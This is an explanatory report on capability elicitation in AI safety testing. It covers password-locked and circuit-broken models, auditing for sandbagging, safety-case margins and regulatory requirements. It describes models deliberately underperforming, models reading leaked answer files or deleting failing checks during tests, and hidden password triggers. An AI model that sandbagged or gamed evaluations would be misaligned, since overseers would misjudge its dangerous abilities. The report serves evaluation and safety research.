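| Reasoning allowed, maximum effort | 72 (48%) | 21 replies cut off, 12 refusals, and 9 right answers that the scorer rejected |
| Scorer accepts "1,024" as well as "1024" | 81 (54%) | The cut-off replies and refusals remain |
| Output limit raised from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens | 93 (62%) | No replies cut off, but the refusals remain |
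| Prompt explains that the programs are harmless test material | 99 (66%) | 3 refusals left; many slips in following loops by hand |
| Python tool added | 120 (80%) | Mostly misunderstandings of the fault |
| Output limit raised to 32,000 tokens | 121 (81%) | The same misunderstandings |
| Majority vote over five attempts | 122 (81%) | The same wrong answer in most attempts |

The refusals, cut-off replies and rejected answers are spurious failures. Following a loop by hand when the model could run code is a trade-off in METR's terms, and giving the model a Python tool fixes most of those cases. The misunderstandings appear to be real failures. Since the last two changes cost a lot and add almost nothing, the team drops both and keeps the set-up that scored 80%.

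On the 50 evaluation questions, the answer-only prompt gets 9 right (18%) and the chosen set-up gets 38 (76%). The team reads all 50 transcripts, including the successes. In one failure, the Python tool crashed, and the model gets the question right when the team reruns it. In three of the successes, the model found a file of answers left in its working folder. The team deletes the file and reruns those three questions, and the model solves only one.

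The final score is therefore 38 + 1 − 2 = 37 out of 50, or 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 86%. One of the remaining failures is a refusal. Under METR's rules, the team could count it as a success, which would raise the score to 76%, so the report gives both figures. It also gives the initial score before repairs, the answer-only score and the settings. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is only "a claim about a testing configuration".

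### When to stop

Further work will probably add little once larger budgets and higher effort no longer raise the score by more than chance would, and the transcripts contain mostly real failures.

To look for a plateau without rerunning the model at each token budget, METR runs it once with a large budget, then calculates the score at every smaller budget by counting unfinished runs as failures. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32 million tokens per attempt, but its performance improved only modestly after the first 5 million. For Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, the curve was still rising at the limit of 8 million, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. A rise near the limit can occur just because the model hurries to submit its answers before it runs out of tokens.

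A flat curve shows only that the technique the team varied no longer raises the score, so it makes sense to try at least one different kind of technique before stopping. On some tasks, such as AISI's hacking tests, the curve doesn't flatten within the budget. The team should then publish the whole curve and describe its last point as the best score so far.

Testers often run out of time before they run out of techniques to try. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If they turn up something surprising or worrying, AISI spends one to two weeks on elicitation tailored to the model, and in the most serious cases several weeks working with outside experts and studying human users. AISI acknowledges that it doesn't know how often the quick tests miss something slower ones would have found. A quick test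 that blocks reasoning is especially risky here, because a low score would end the investigation before anybody tried harder to draw out the model's abilities.

### Scores that are too high

Efforts to raise a model's score can also raise it for the wrong reasons. For example, the model may have seen the answers in training. METR wants specific evidence of this before a team excludes a task, such as long passages copied from a known solution, or a finished program written on the first try where people need several rounds of debugging. A high score alone is not enough, because a team could then dismiss any ability it didn't expect. Keeping the questions or answers private makes it less likely that the model has seen them.

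During a test, a model with tools may search the web for answers, find a solution file, or delete the checks its program fails. Teams can turn off internet access when the task doesn't need it and search transcripts for these shortcuts. METR's screening model caught 95% of known reward hacks in a separate collection, so it probably misses a few.

Errors in the tasks can also raise a model's score, and a team that reads only the failures will correct only the errors that lowered it. METR acknowledges that its removal of seven faulty tasks from the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max results had this bias. Teams can reduce the bias by reading a sample of the successes too. But a team could also discard successes to make a model look weaker, so METR allows changes to a task on these grounds only if there is a clear bug or if people now find the task significantly easier than before.

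Choosing the best result after seeing the scores also inflates them. To see how long a time horizon its tasks could measure, METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. It was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warns that this figure is much too high, because the imaginary agent gets the score of whichever real agent was luckiest on each task.

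A tester can also correct a multiple-choice score for guessing. If each question has *m* options and the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, the share of questions it really knows is

(score − 1/*m*) ÷ (1 − 1/*m*)

A model would therefore score 40% on four-option questions by solving only 20% of them and guessing the rest at random. Models can often rule out an option or two before guessing, which makes the correction too small. Questions that require a written answer, like the numbers in the worked example, are much harder to guess.

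## How well do elicitation methods find an ability that is known to be there?

A team that raises a model's score from 18% to 74% can't tell how much of the model's ability it has missed, because nobody knows the best score the model could reach. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it. Fine-tuning on a few correct examples usually recovers nearly all of the hidden performance. Prompting is less reliable, and in some experiments even fine-tuning failed to recover an ability hidden in one particular way.

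Researchers often measure how much of the hidden performance a method recovers:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (unlocked score − locked score)

Suppose a model scores 20% with its ability hidden and 70% with the ability available. A method that raises the score from 20% to 60% has recovered 40 of the 50 lost points, or 80%.

### Locking an ability behind a password

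In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained *password-locked models*, which perform well on a task only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise answer like a much weaker model.

For their programming test, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek to give good answers when it saw the password and to imitate the answers of Pythia-1B, a far weaker model, when it didn't. The password, which appeared at both the start and the end of the prompt, was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model had to learn to respond to one particular sentence.

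The password contains no information about the problem, so a high score with it shows that the ability is still in the model. Without that check, a tester might blame the elicitation method for a low score when the locking had destroyed the ability. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) instead checks for the correct solution in the model's chain of thought.

### How many demonstrations are enough

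Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the abilities without using the password. They fine-tuned each locked model on correct solutions to problems they hadn't used to lock it, and measured its score on another set of problems.

| Task | Demonstrations needed | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Often one for most of the hidden performance | Close to the score with the password |
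| MATH, with written steps | Often one for most of the hidden performance | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | Few | Well below the score with the password |
| MMLU, answer-only | A few hundred | Close to the score with the password |

MMLU probably needed more demonstrations because each one contains so little information. The correct letter out of four carries at most two bits, so four demonstrations carry at most eight bits, which a model can easily memorise. A full written solution gives the model much more to imitate.

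The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. Some solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often got the problems wrong. Locked models given these solutions did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password, however many solutions they were given. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's safety tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

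Demonstrations can also be correct but hard for the model to imitate. This probably caused the poor result on explaining mistakes, because the model recovered nearly all of its performance when the demonstrations came from a version of itself that the researchers had trained for the task.

A team may have good demonstrations for only some of the problems it wants to test. In these experiments, fine-tuning on one area of maths restored performance in the others. The effect often carried over between programming and maths, even when the researchers had locked the two with different passwords. On MMLU, whether it carried over depended on the subject.

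### When nobody can write a demonstration

If no one can solve the problems but a computer can check the answers, a team can use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this process 50 times.

This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing programs and explaining mistakes. It worked much less well on maths when the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, because the model's attempts were hardly ever correct, so there was almost nothing to reward.

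Suppose a locked model solves one problem in 1,000. In about half of the rounds, all 640 of its answers will be wrong. In most of the others, the 64 "best" answers will consist of one correct answer and 63 wrong ones chosen at random. A model that solves 20% of the problems will produce about 128 correct answers to choose from in the first round.

Fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often led to high scores in fewer steps. But the method is weakest on problems that people can't solve and the model almost never solves by default, which is where a tester would need it most.

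### Circuit-broken models

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compares several elicitation methods on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. It uses password-locked models and *circuit-broken models*, which have a second layer of protection. Further training disrupts their internal calculations only when the password is missing.

One of the methods was *activation steering*, in which researchers change a model's internal numbers, its *activations*, while it runs, usually by adding a fixed amount in a chosen direction. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), steering failed to recover hidden abilities in *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover them, except on programming, where only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues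 therefore recommended fine-tuning.

Multiple-choice questions may be easier because the model only has to produce one correct letter, and results on them can be misleading. Le and colleagues applied their own form of steering to one of Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models. The steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the share recovered fell to 35% once they required a coherent reply.

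#### Steering, tried again

Le and colleagues also argue that earlier work judged steering too harshly. Their method sets an activation to the value it has when the model is unlocked, instead of adding to it. In one small model, the activation was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the activation reached about 31, then rose sharply. Setting it to zero, another common form of steering, left it below that threshold and recovered only about a third of the gap on average.

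Across eleven password-locked models, their method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. (A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than with the password.) Adding random noise to the models recovered almost nothing.

This method is less useful for an ordinary test than it was in this experiment. Le and colleagues had to unlock the model with the password and observe it to know which value to set. Two to five pairs of examples were enough, but a tester who suspects an unseen ability in an ordinary model may not have even one. In one test without the password, the method recovered only about 28%.

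#### Conflicting results on fine-tuning

When Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since its score with the password was within 4 points of the original model's. The two teams built and trained their models separately, so differences in the locks or the fine-tuning could explain why fine-tuning worked for only one team. Either way, a model can keep an ability that a reasonable attempt at fine-tuning fails to recover.

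Researchers also report different results for *anti-refusal training*, which is fine-tuning on helpful answers to requests that the model would normally refuse. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, cite *The Elicitation Game* as one of the studies in which this training restored the performance of locked models. In their own tests, refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tasks got worse. They note that earlier studies often trained on requests much closer to the test questions, which would make success more likely.

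Taylor and colleagues fully restored the performance of every locked model by fine-tuning it on a single correct solution from the test itself, whereas prompting was unreliable. Training on other tests helped a model locked on many tasks, but not one locked on a single task. A team should therefore take its demonstrations from the same kind of task as the test, while keeping the test questions out of the training.

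### Did fine-tuning reveal the ability or teach it?

Taylor and colleagues used noughts and crosses as one of their tasks. After training on one winning game, most of the models won nearly every time, including models with no hidden ability. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves that the training had just taught it.

The same problem can affect harder tests. In a set of hacking tasks, training on one demonstration raised a locked model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 or so points must have come from something besides unlocking the model. The training could have taught the model something, or it could have removed an existing, ordinary obstacle.

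A password shows how large a model's hidden ability is, but ordinary models have no password. Researchers have tried several other ways to tell whether an elicitation method reveals an existing ability or teaches a new one.

To check whether training revealed an ability or taught it, a team can give the same training to a similar model that lacks the ability. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), models that had apparently lost an ability through fine-tuning relearned it from less data than a control model needed. A fair comparison is hard to find, however. Taylor and colleagues saw gains of 10 points on some tests in models that nobody had locked. The training may have taught these models something, or they too may have had unseen abilities.

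In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) studied training meant to make a model forget certain facts. They retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on others that could not be inferred from the first set. For example, a model can't use the date of one event to work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the retrained model gets the second set right, it must have kept those facts through the unlearning.

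The retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original models had after the same retraining. This is the cleanest of these controls, but it works best for facts. Practising some maths problems makes a model better at others, so the same experiment with maths couldn't show whether retraining had recovered an ability or taught it. Deeb and Roger removed questions that tested skills from one of their datasets for this reason.

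Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on bad demonstrations, which were the weak model's answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, much less than with good demonstrations. A small part of the recovery in their main experiments may therefore have come from training itself rather than the content of the solutions.

**Measure how much the model had to learn.** A model that already has an ability should need little information from the training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to count this information in bits. Before the model trains on each example, the tester measures its *loss*, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's predictions. If the model finds four options equally likely, the loss is 2 bits. If it is certain of the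 correct one, the loss is 0. Then

excess description length = sum over the training examples of (loss on that example − final loss on new examples)

Suppose two models both start at 2 bits per question and end at 0.5 bits after training on 1,000 questions. One drops to 0.5 after ten examples, so it absorbs about 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. The other improves steadily, averaging 0.75 bits above its final level, so it absorbs about 1,000 × 0.75 = 750 bits. Their final scores could be identical, but the first result looks much more like training revealed an ability the model already had.

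A small number of bits doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, though, because a short trick also takes little information to teach, as the noughts-and-crosses example shows. Donoway and colleagues support their measure with proofs and simple model cases, but they don't give a number of bits above which training counts as teaching. Deeb and Roger make a similar objection to judging by the speed of relearning, because nobody can say what speed is suspicious without a reliable baseline.

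In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained only a small share of the parameters that training would normally adjust. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. With 5% of the parameters, training on examples of this behaviour reached 64% of the effect of full training. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in this model. With too few parameters the model learned nothing, and with all of them the difference between the existing behaviour and the other two disappeared. So far, they have shown this for habits of behaviour, and a difficult skill might not work the same way.

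### Do the results apply to ordinary models?

Abilities hidden by a password lock are probably easier to elicit than many that are hidden naturally. A password lock is a simple rule that the researchers add late in training. They also usually train the model to be good at the hidden task, which may make the ability easier to elicit than it would be in an ordinary model. And they first train the weak model to imitate good answers so that some of its attempts are right, which gives reinforcement learning correct answers to reward.

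To find out how much it matters that the lock was added late, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some small models, with 18 million parameters, that had the lock from the start. The models learned to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Fine-tuning unlocked these models too, but it needed two to four times as many demonstrations as it did for models locked after training. This is reassuring, although the models are much smaller than commercial ones.

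Artificial hiding can also make an ability harder to recover, as in circuit-broken models. Deeb and Roger taught models randomly generated birthdays and then tried to make the models forget them. Their results suggest that models can forget facts more thoroughly if they learned them in a short extra round of training rather than in their original training, so tests on added facts may make recovery look harder than it usually is.

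An answer-only test differs from both of these obstacles because the block is in the test, not the model. The model may need only permission to write out its steps. Fine-tuning on bare answers might not help, because the model would still have to finish its calculation before the first token. In the MMLU experiment, "full recovery" meant matching the answer-only score the model got with the password, and it might have scored higher with written reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues also say that password-locked models don't show what a model could do with tools or much more training.

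Fine-tuning can even lower a score. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to show certain traits. The model lost more of its ability to answer GPQA's science questions when GPT-4.1 had written the reasoning in the training examples than when Qwen had written its own. Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from another model could disrupt the way a reasoning model works. For open-ended tasks such as research, good demonstrations may not exist. A team that fine-tunes a model should therefore keep the original, test both, and check that the training hasn't damaged unrelated abilities.

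All of these methods can also be less effective on a model that underperforms on purpose.

Even so, a team can use a locked model to check its own procedure. It can lock a copy of an open model on tasks like those in its test, then have colleagues who don't know the password apply the procedure and see how much of the hidden performance they recover. A procedure that recovers only half is too weak to rely on. Even one that recovers everything could still miss an ability that is harder to reach, because this is a fairly easy test.

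## When can a low score support a decision that a model is safe?

A low score is evidence that a model is safe only if a dangerous model would have scored higher on the same test. To judge this, testers need to check how closely the test resembles the dangerous task and whether they got the model to perform as well as a real attacker could. They also need to check that the score is far enough below the danger level to allow for any ability they missed.

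### The inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries use them too. For AI, the simplest kind is an *inability argument*:

1. Any model that could help someone cause a certain serious harm would score at least 60% on this test.
2. This model scores below 60%.
3. So it can't help with that harm, and the developer may release it.

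The conclusion follows if both statements above it are true, but blocking the model's reasoning can make statement 1 false. A model that needs written steps to plan an attack may score 38% when it has to answer at once, but still be able to plan the attack when a user lets it reason.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual argument in more detail. A *red team*, a group that plays the part of attackers, works out how someone could cause unacceptable harm with an unrestricted version of the model. It then designs *proxy tasks*, chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out those plans. The developer fine-tunes the model to do the tasks, and the model still fails. For this to show that the model is safe, several things must hold:

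- A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real thing.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability.
- The model won't gain the ability later, through updates or learning.
- The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people who will use the model, and as the model itself.

None of these can safely be assumed. For example, fine-tuning failed to recover most of the hidden ability in one of the circuit-broken models.

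Proxy tasks can also be harder than the real ones in ways that don't matter to an attacker. A biology exam might ask about obscure facts that aren't needed to grow a pathogen, so a model could fail it and still give an attacker useful help. An inability argument works best with tasks that are easier than the real ones but that no attacker could skip.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends that experts agree on the threshold while they design the test, not after they have the results. It also recommends testing abilities somewhat below the threshold, so that testers can see a model approaching it.

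An argument that a model is safe because it can't do a harmful task has to hold even with every restriction removed, so a refusal can't count as failing the task. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies' safety reports rarely gave results from both before and after the companies added safety measures. If a report gives only the score from after, readers can't tell whether the model was unable to help or refused.

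The argument also assumes that the model isn't underperforming on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that tests of behaviour alone can never show that a model lacks an ability unless the model cooperates. It proves that a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator can draw could answer exactly as a weaker model would. But the proof shows only that such answers exist, and the theory doesn't cover whether a real model could work them out.

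### A threshold of 60%

Suppose a developer has 200 questions about planning a cyberattack. Its experts have agreed that a model scoring 60% or more could give attackers serious help. A tester tells the model to reply with the answer only, and it gets 76 right, or 38%. The 95% confidence interval is

0.38 ± 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 200)

or about 31% to 45%. Even the top of this range is 15 points below the threshold, so the model looks safe.

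A colleague then runs the same questions with reasoning switched on. The model gets 114 right, or 57%, with an interval of about 50% to 64%. The threshold lies inside that interval, so the result no longer rules out a dangerous level of ability.

The interval for the answer-only test was calculated correctly, but it shows only how much the score might change with another 200 questions of the same kind, asked in the same way, and not how much it might change if someone asked differently. With 2,000 questions and the same 38% score, the interval would have shrunk to about 36% to 40%, and the developer would have been more confident in a misleading result.

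If the score stayed at 57%, the developer would need about 1,050 questions to bring the top of the interval below 60%. That would establish how well the model does with reasoning alone, but it might still do better with tools, a larger token budget or a better prompt.

### Estimating a safety margin

A developer can allow for such improvements by adding a safety margin:

top of the confidence interval + safety margin < threshold

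To estimate how large the margin should be, METR (2024) measured how much various improvements raised the scores of GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks, including programming, web research and a few hacking problems. With a simple scaffold, GPT-4 solved about 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version solved about 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 points, about as much as its best agent gained from using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

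METR then tried to improve the June version. It changed the prompts, added tools, and trained another model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight actions at every step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

If the developer in the example uses a margin of 8 points, the model clearly fails with reasoning on (64 + 8 = 72) but passes with the answer-only score (45 + 8 = 53). METR measured the 8 points on a model that OpenAI had already trained well and that could reason in steps. A margin of that size doesn't make up for blocking reasoning, which lowered the score by 19 points in this example. The developer has to remove the block before adding the margin. To pass, the model would then have to score about 45% or less with reasoning on.

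The 8-point gain is also uncertain. METR gives a margin of 6 points either way for both the 30% and the 38%. The two errors probably aren't independent, because both agents attempted the same tasks, but if they were, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 17 points. A cautious developer who assumed a gain of 17 points would need a score of about 36% or less.

METR gives reasons why its figures might be too high or too low. It chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for its agents, which would exaggerate gains. But OpenAI may already have trained the model on ordinary tasks like these, and there may be more room for improvement on dangerous ones. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, and left out several obvious techniques. The experiment also predates reasoning models, and more recent gains can be much larger. For example, OpenAI changed two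 settings of the harness and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 25 points.

So it makes more sense for a developer to estimate the margin for its own model and test than to use METR's. It could ask another team to spend a few more weeks on some of the tasks and see how much the score rises. It could also try its procedure on locked models. If the procedure recovers only 80% of the hidden performance there, the 19 points gained in the example might be 80% of about 24, which would put the model at 62%. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because locked abilities tend to be easier to recover than natural ones.

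A margin also has to cover gains in capability after the test. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried to put an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months, based partly on the trend in time horizons. If horizons doubled every four months, the model's 2 hours 42 minutes would become about 7 hours 40 minutes in six months. A conclusion based on such a forecast holds only for the period the forecast covers, so the developer needs to test again before that period ends.

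### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can meet them. The chapter's chairs expected the rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The European Commission can enforce the rules for these models from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

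Appendix 3.2 of the chapter covers elicitation. Signatories commit to using at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. The examples include adjusting the computation a model uses while answering, changing rate limits, adding scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning, and improving prompts. At a minimum, elicitation has to match two things:

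- what the misusers in the developer's own risk scenarios could do
- how the developer expects people to use the model, including the tools and scaffolds they will have

The appendix doesn't mention chain of thought. But an answer-only test of a model that will be sold with reasoning matches neither of these, so a developer would struggle to justify relying on such a test.

The Code also requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, later improvements in the model, and attackers getting around safeguards. The developer chooses the size of the margin and must explain it in a report to the EU's AI Office.

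That report must describe how the developer elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples would be enough to reveal a test in which every reply is a single letter. The public may never see these samples, though, because developers send the full reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only when needed.

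A low score can also let a developer skip outside testing. If a new model scores no higher than an earlier, accepted model on simple benchmarks, and nothing else suggests more risk, the developer can treat it as "similarly safe". But if the developer blocked reasoning only in the new model's tests, a more capable model could qualify for this exemption. To guard against this, the Code applies its usual standards to those benchmarks and calls for a wide margin.

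### What companies promise and disclose

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes which abilities OpenAI tracks and what safeguards they require. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI regards any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI plans to run cheap automated tests often and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. After a low score, it still has to judge how far the model's true ability might exceed that score.

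Anthropic's original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under an earlier version, Anthropic could release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which amounts to a safety margin. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies on Risk Reports and includes rules on when outside reviewers get access and what they can see. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review since April and has had to approve the reviewers.

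The motivated-bad-actor target in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety is the closest of the three companies' statements to the Code's standard of matching misusers, but a research paper doesn't bind a company as a policy would.

What developers disclose varies more than what they promise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, compared eight developers' disclosures with Appendix 3.2 in 2025:

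| Developer and model | Elicitation disclosed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extended thinking in weapons-related and alignment tests; flexible token limits in hacking tests; tools; prompts revised after studying failures; a version without refusals |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges; tools; a version without refusals, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant" |
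| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds that include chain of thought; tools; 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests; varied prompts |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned |

Anthropic's report showed that reasoning was on in the weapons-related tests. OpenAI applied elicitation techniques "where relevant", but its report didn't specify which ones it used in which tests, so a reader couldn't check whether any particular low score came from a well-elicited model. The five developers in the last row may have done some elicitation, but the row gives outsiders no reason to trust a low score from them.

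*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether a margin of 8 points is large enough. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so some may do better in practice.

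These documents can have legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer in California can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own policy, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. If a company promises only to act "as appropriate", it is hard to show that it broke that promise.

### Time and access for outside testers

In 2024, METR tested early versions of o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, apparently in about ten days, and couldn't confidently set an upper bound on their abilities. The models were good at reasoning and planning, and small changes to the scaffold raised their scores substantially. Even after those changes, many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The scores therefore underestimated the models' abilities by an unknown amount, and METR was right to report that it had no upper bound instead of treating its last score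 before the deadline as one.

Outside testers often have even less time. UK AISI and Apollo, another testing organisation, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. It also calls for enough computing power to repeat runs, and enough engineering support to find and fix the bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable.

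Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | What testers receive | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Permission to query the model, sometimes with its chain of thought; minimal information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internal data, such as token probabilities; substantial information | Models with much greater abilities than earlier ones |
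| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, including fine-tuning; comprehensive information | Cases where the decision to release depends on the results, among others |

When a developer relies on an inability argument, the release depends on the test results. By this standard, the developer should give outside testers AL3, because AL1 would rule out fine-tuning, which *Safety Cases* treats as standard. Reading the chain of thought can still help testers distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit.

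With wider access, a tester might leak secrets or work out a model's size from its token probabilities, and the developer's staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think that restricted software interfaces, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms would probably control these risks, as they do in other industries. They add that companies already invite outside testers voluntarily, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. This is weak support for AL3, because companies have usually given these testers only limited access so far.

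METR has continued to work with developers, and its most recent assessments cover GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies have supplied access and tokens. It has also assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement.

### How much elicitation is enough?

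A developer might object that requiring complete elicitation would prevent any release, because there is always another technique to try. Extreme elicitation can also overstate the risk. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, let models submit hundreds of answers per task and often showed them the score for each one. Nobody trying to make a biological weapon gets a reliable score after each attempt. A false alarm can also do harm if it keeps a useful model from doctors and researchers.

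The cost of computing alone is a weaker objection, at least for large companies. AISI puts the cost of a 50-million-token run at about $10, so six runs on each of 200 hacking tasks would cost roughly $12,000. Skilled staff and release delays probably cost far more.

Under the EU Code, testing should match the resources of plausible misusers. Suppose the model in the example scores 57% with reasoning on, and 66% inside a scaffold that took expert engineers two months to build. A developer worried about beginners should use the 57%, but one worried about a well-funded criminal group should use the 66%, which is over the threshold even without a margin.

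This is a sensible standard, but the developer has to apply it to the whole period in which people can use the model, not just the day of the test. An expert may publish that scaffold a month after the release, and then any beginner can download it. The problem is worse when a developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone can then fine-tune the model and the developer can't take it back.

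None of this justifies blocking the model's reasoning, since even unskilled misusers with no money can ask a model to write out its steps.

When a score is too close to the threshold to support an inability argument, a developer can still argue that safeguards will prevent misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that is too capable for an inability argument. Its developer instead tries to show that safeguards reduce the risk to that of a less capable model with no safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that other arguments will replace inability arguments as models cross more thresholds.

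OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* uses both arguments for the same models. OpenAI treats them as having High capability in cybersecurity and relies on safeguards to limit that risk. It also concludes that they fall short of Critical, the highest level, because in testing they found vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but couldn't carry out attacks from start to finish on their own. Under-elicitation could undermine either argument, since a developer that underestimates a model may also choose safeguards that are too weak.
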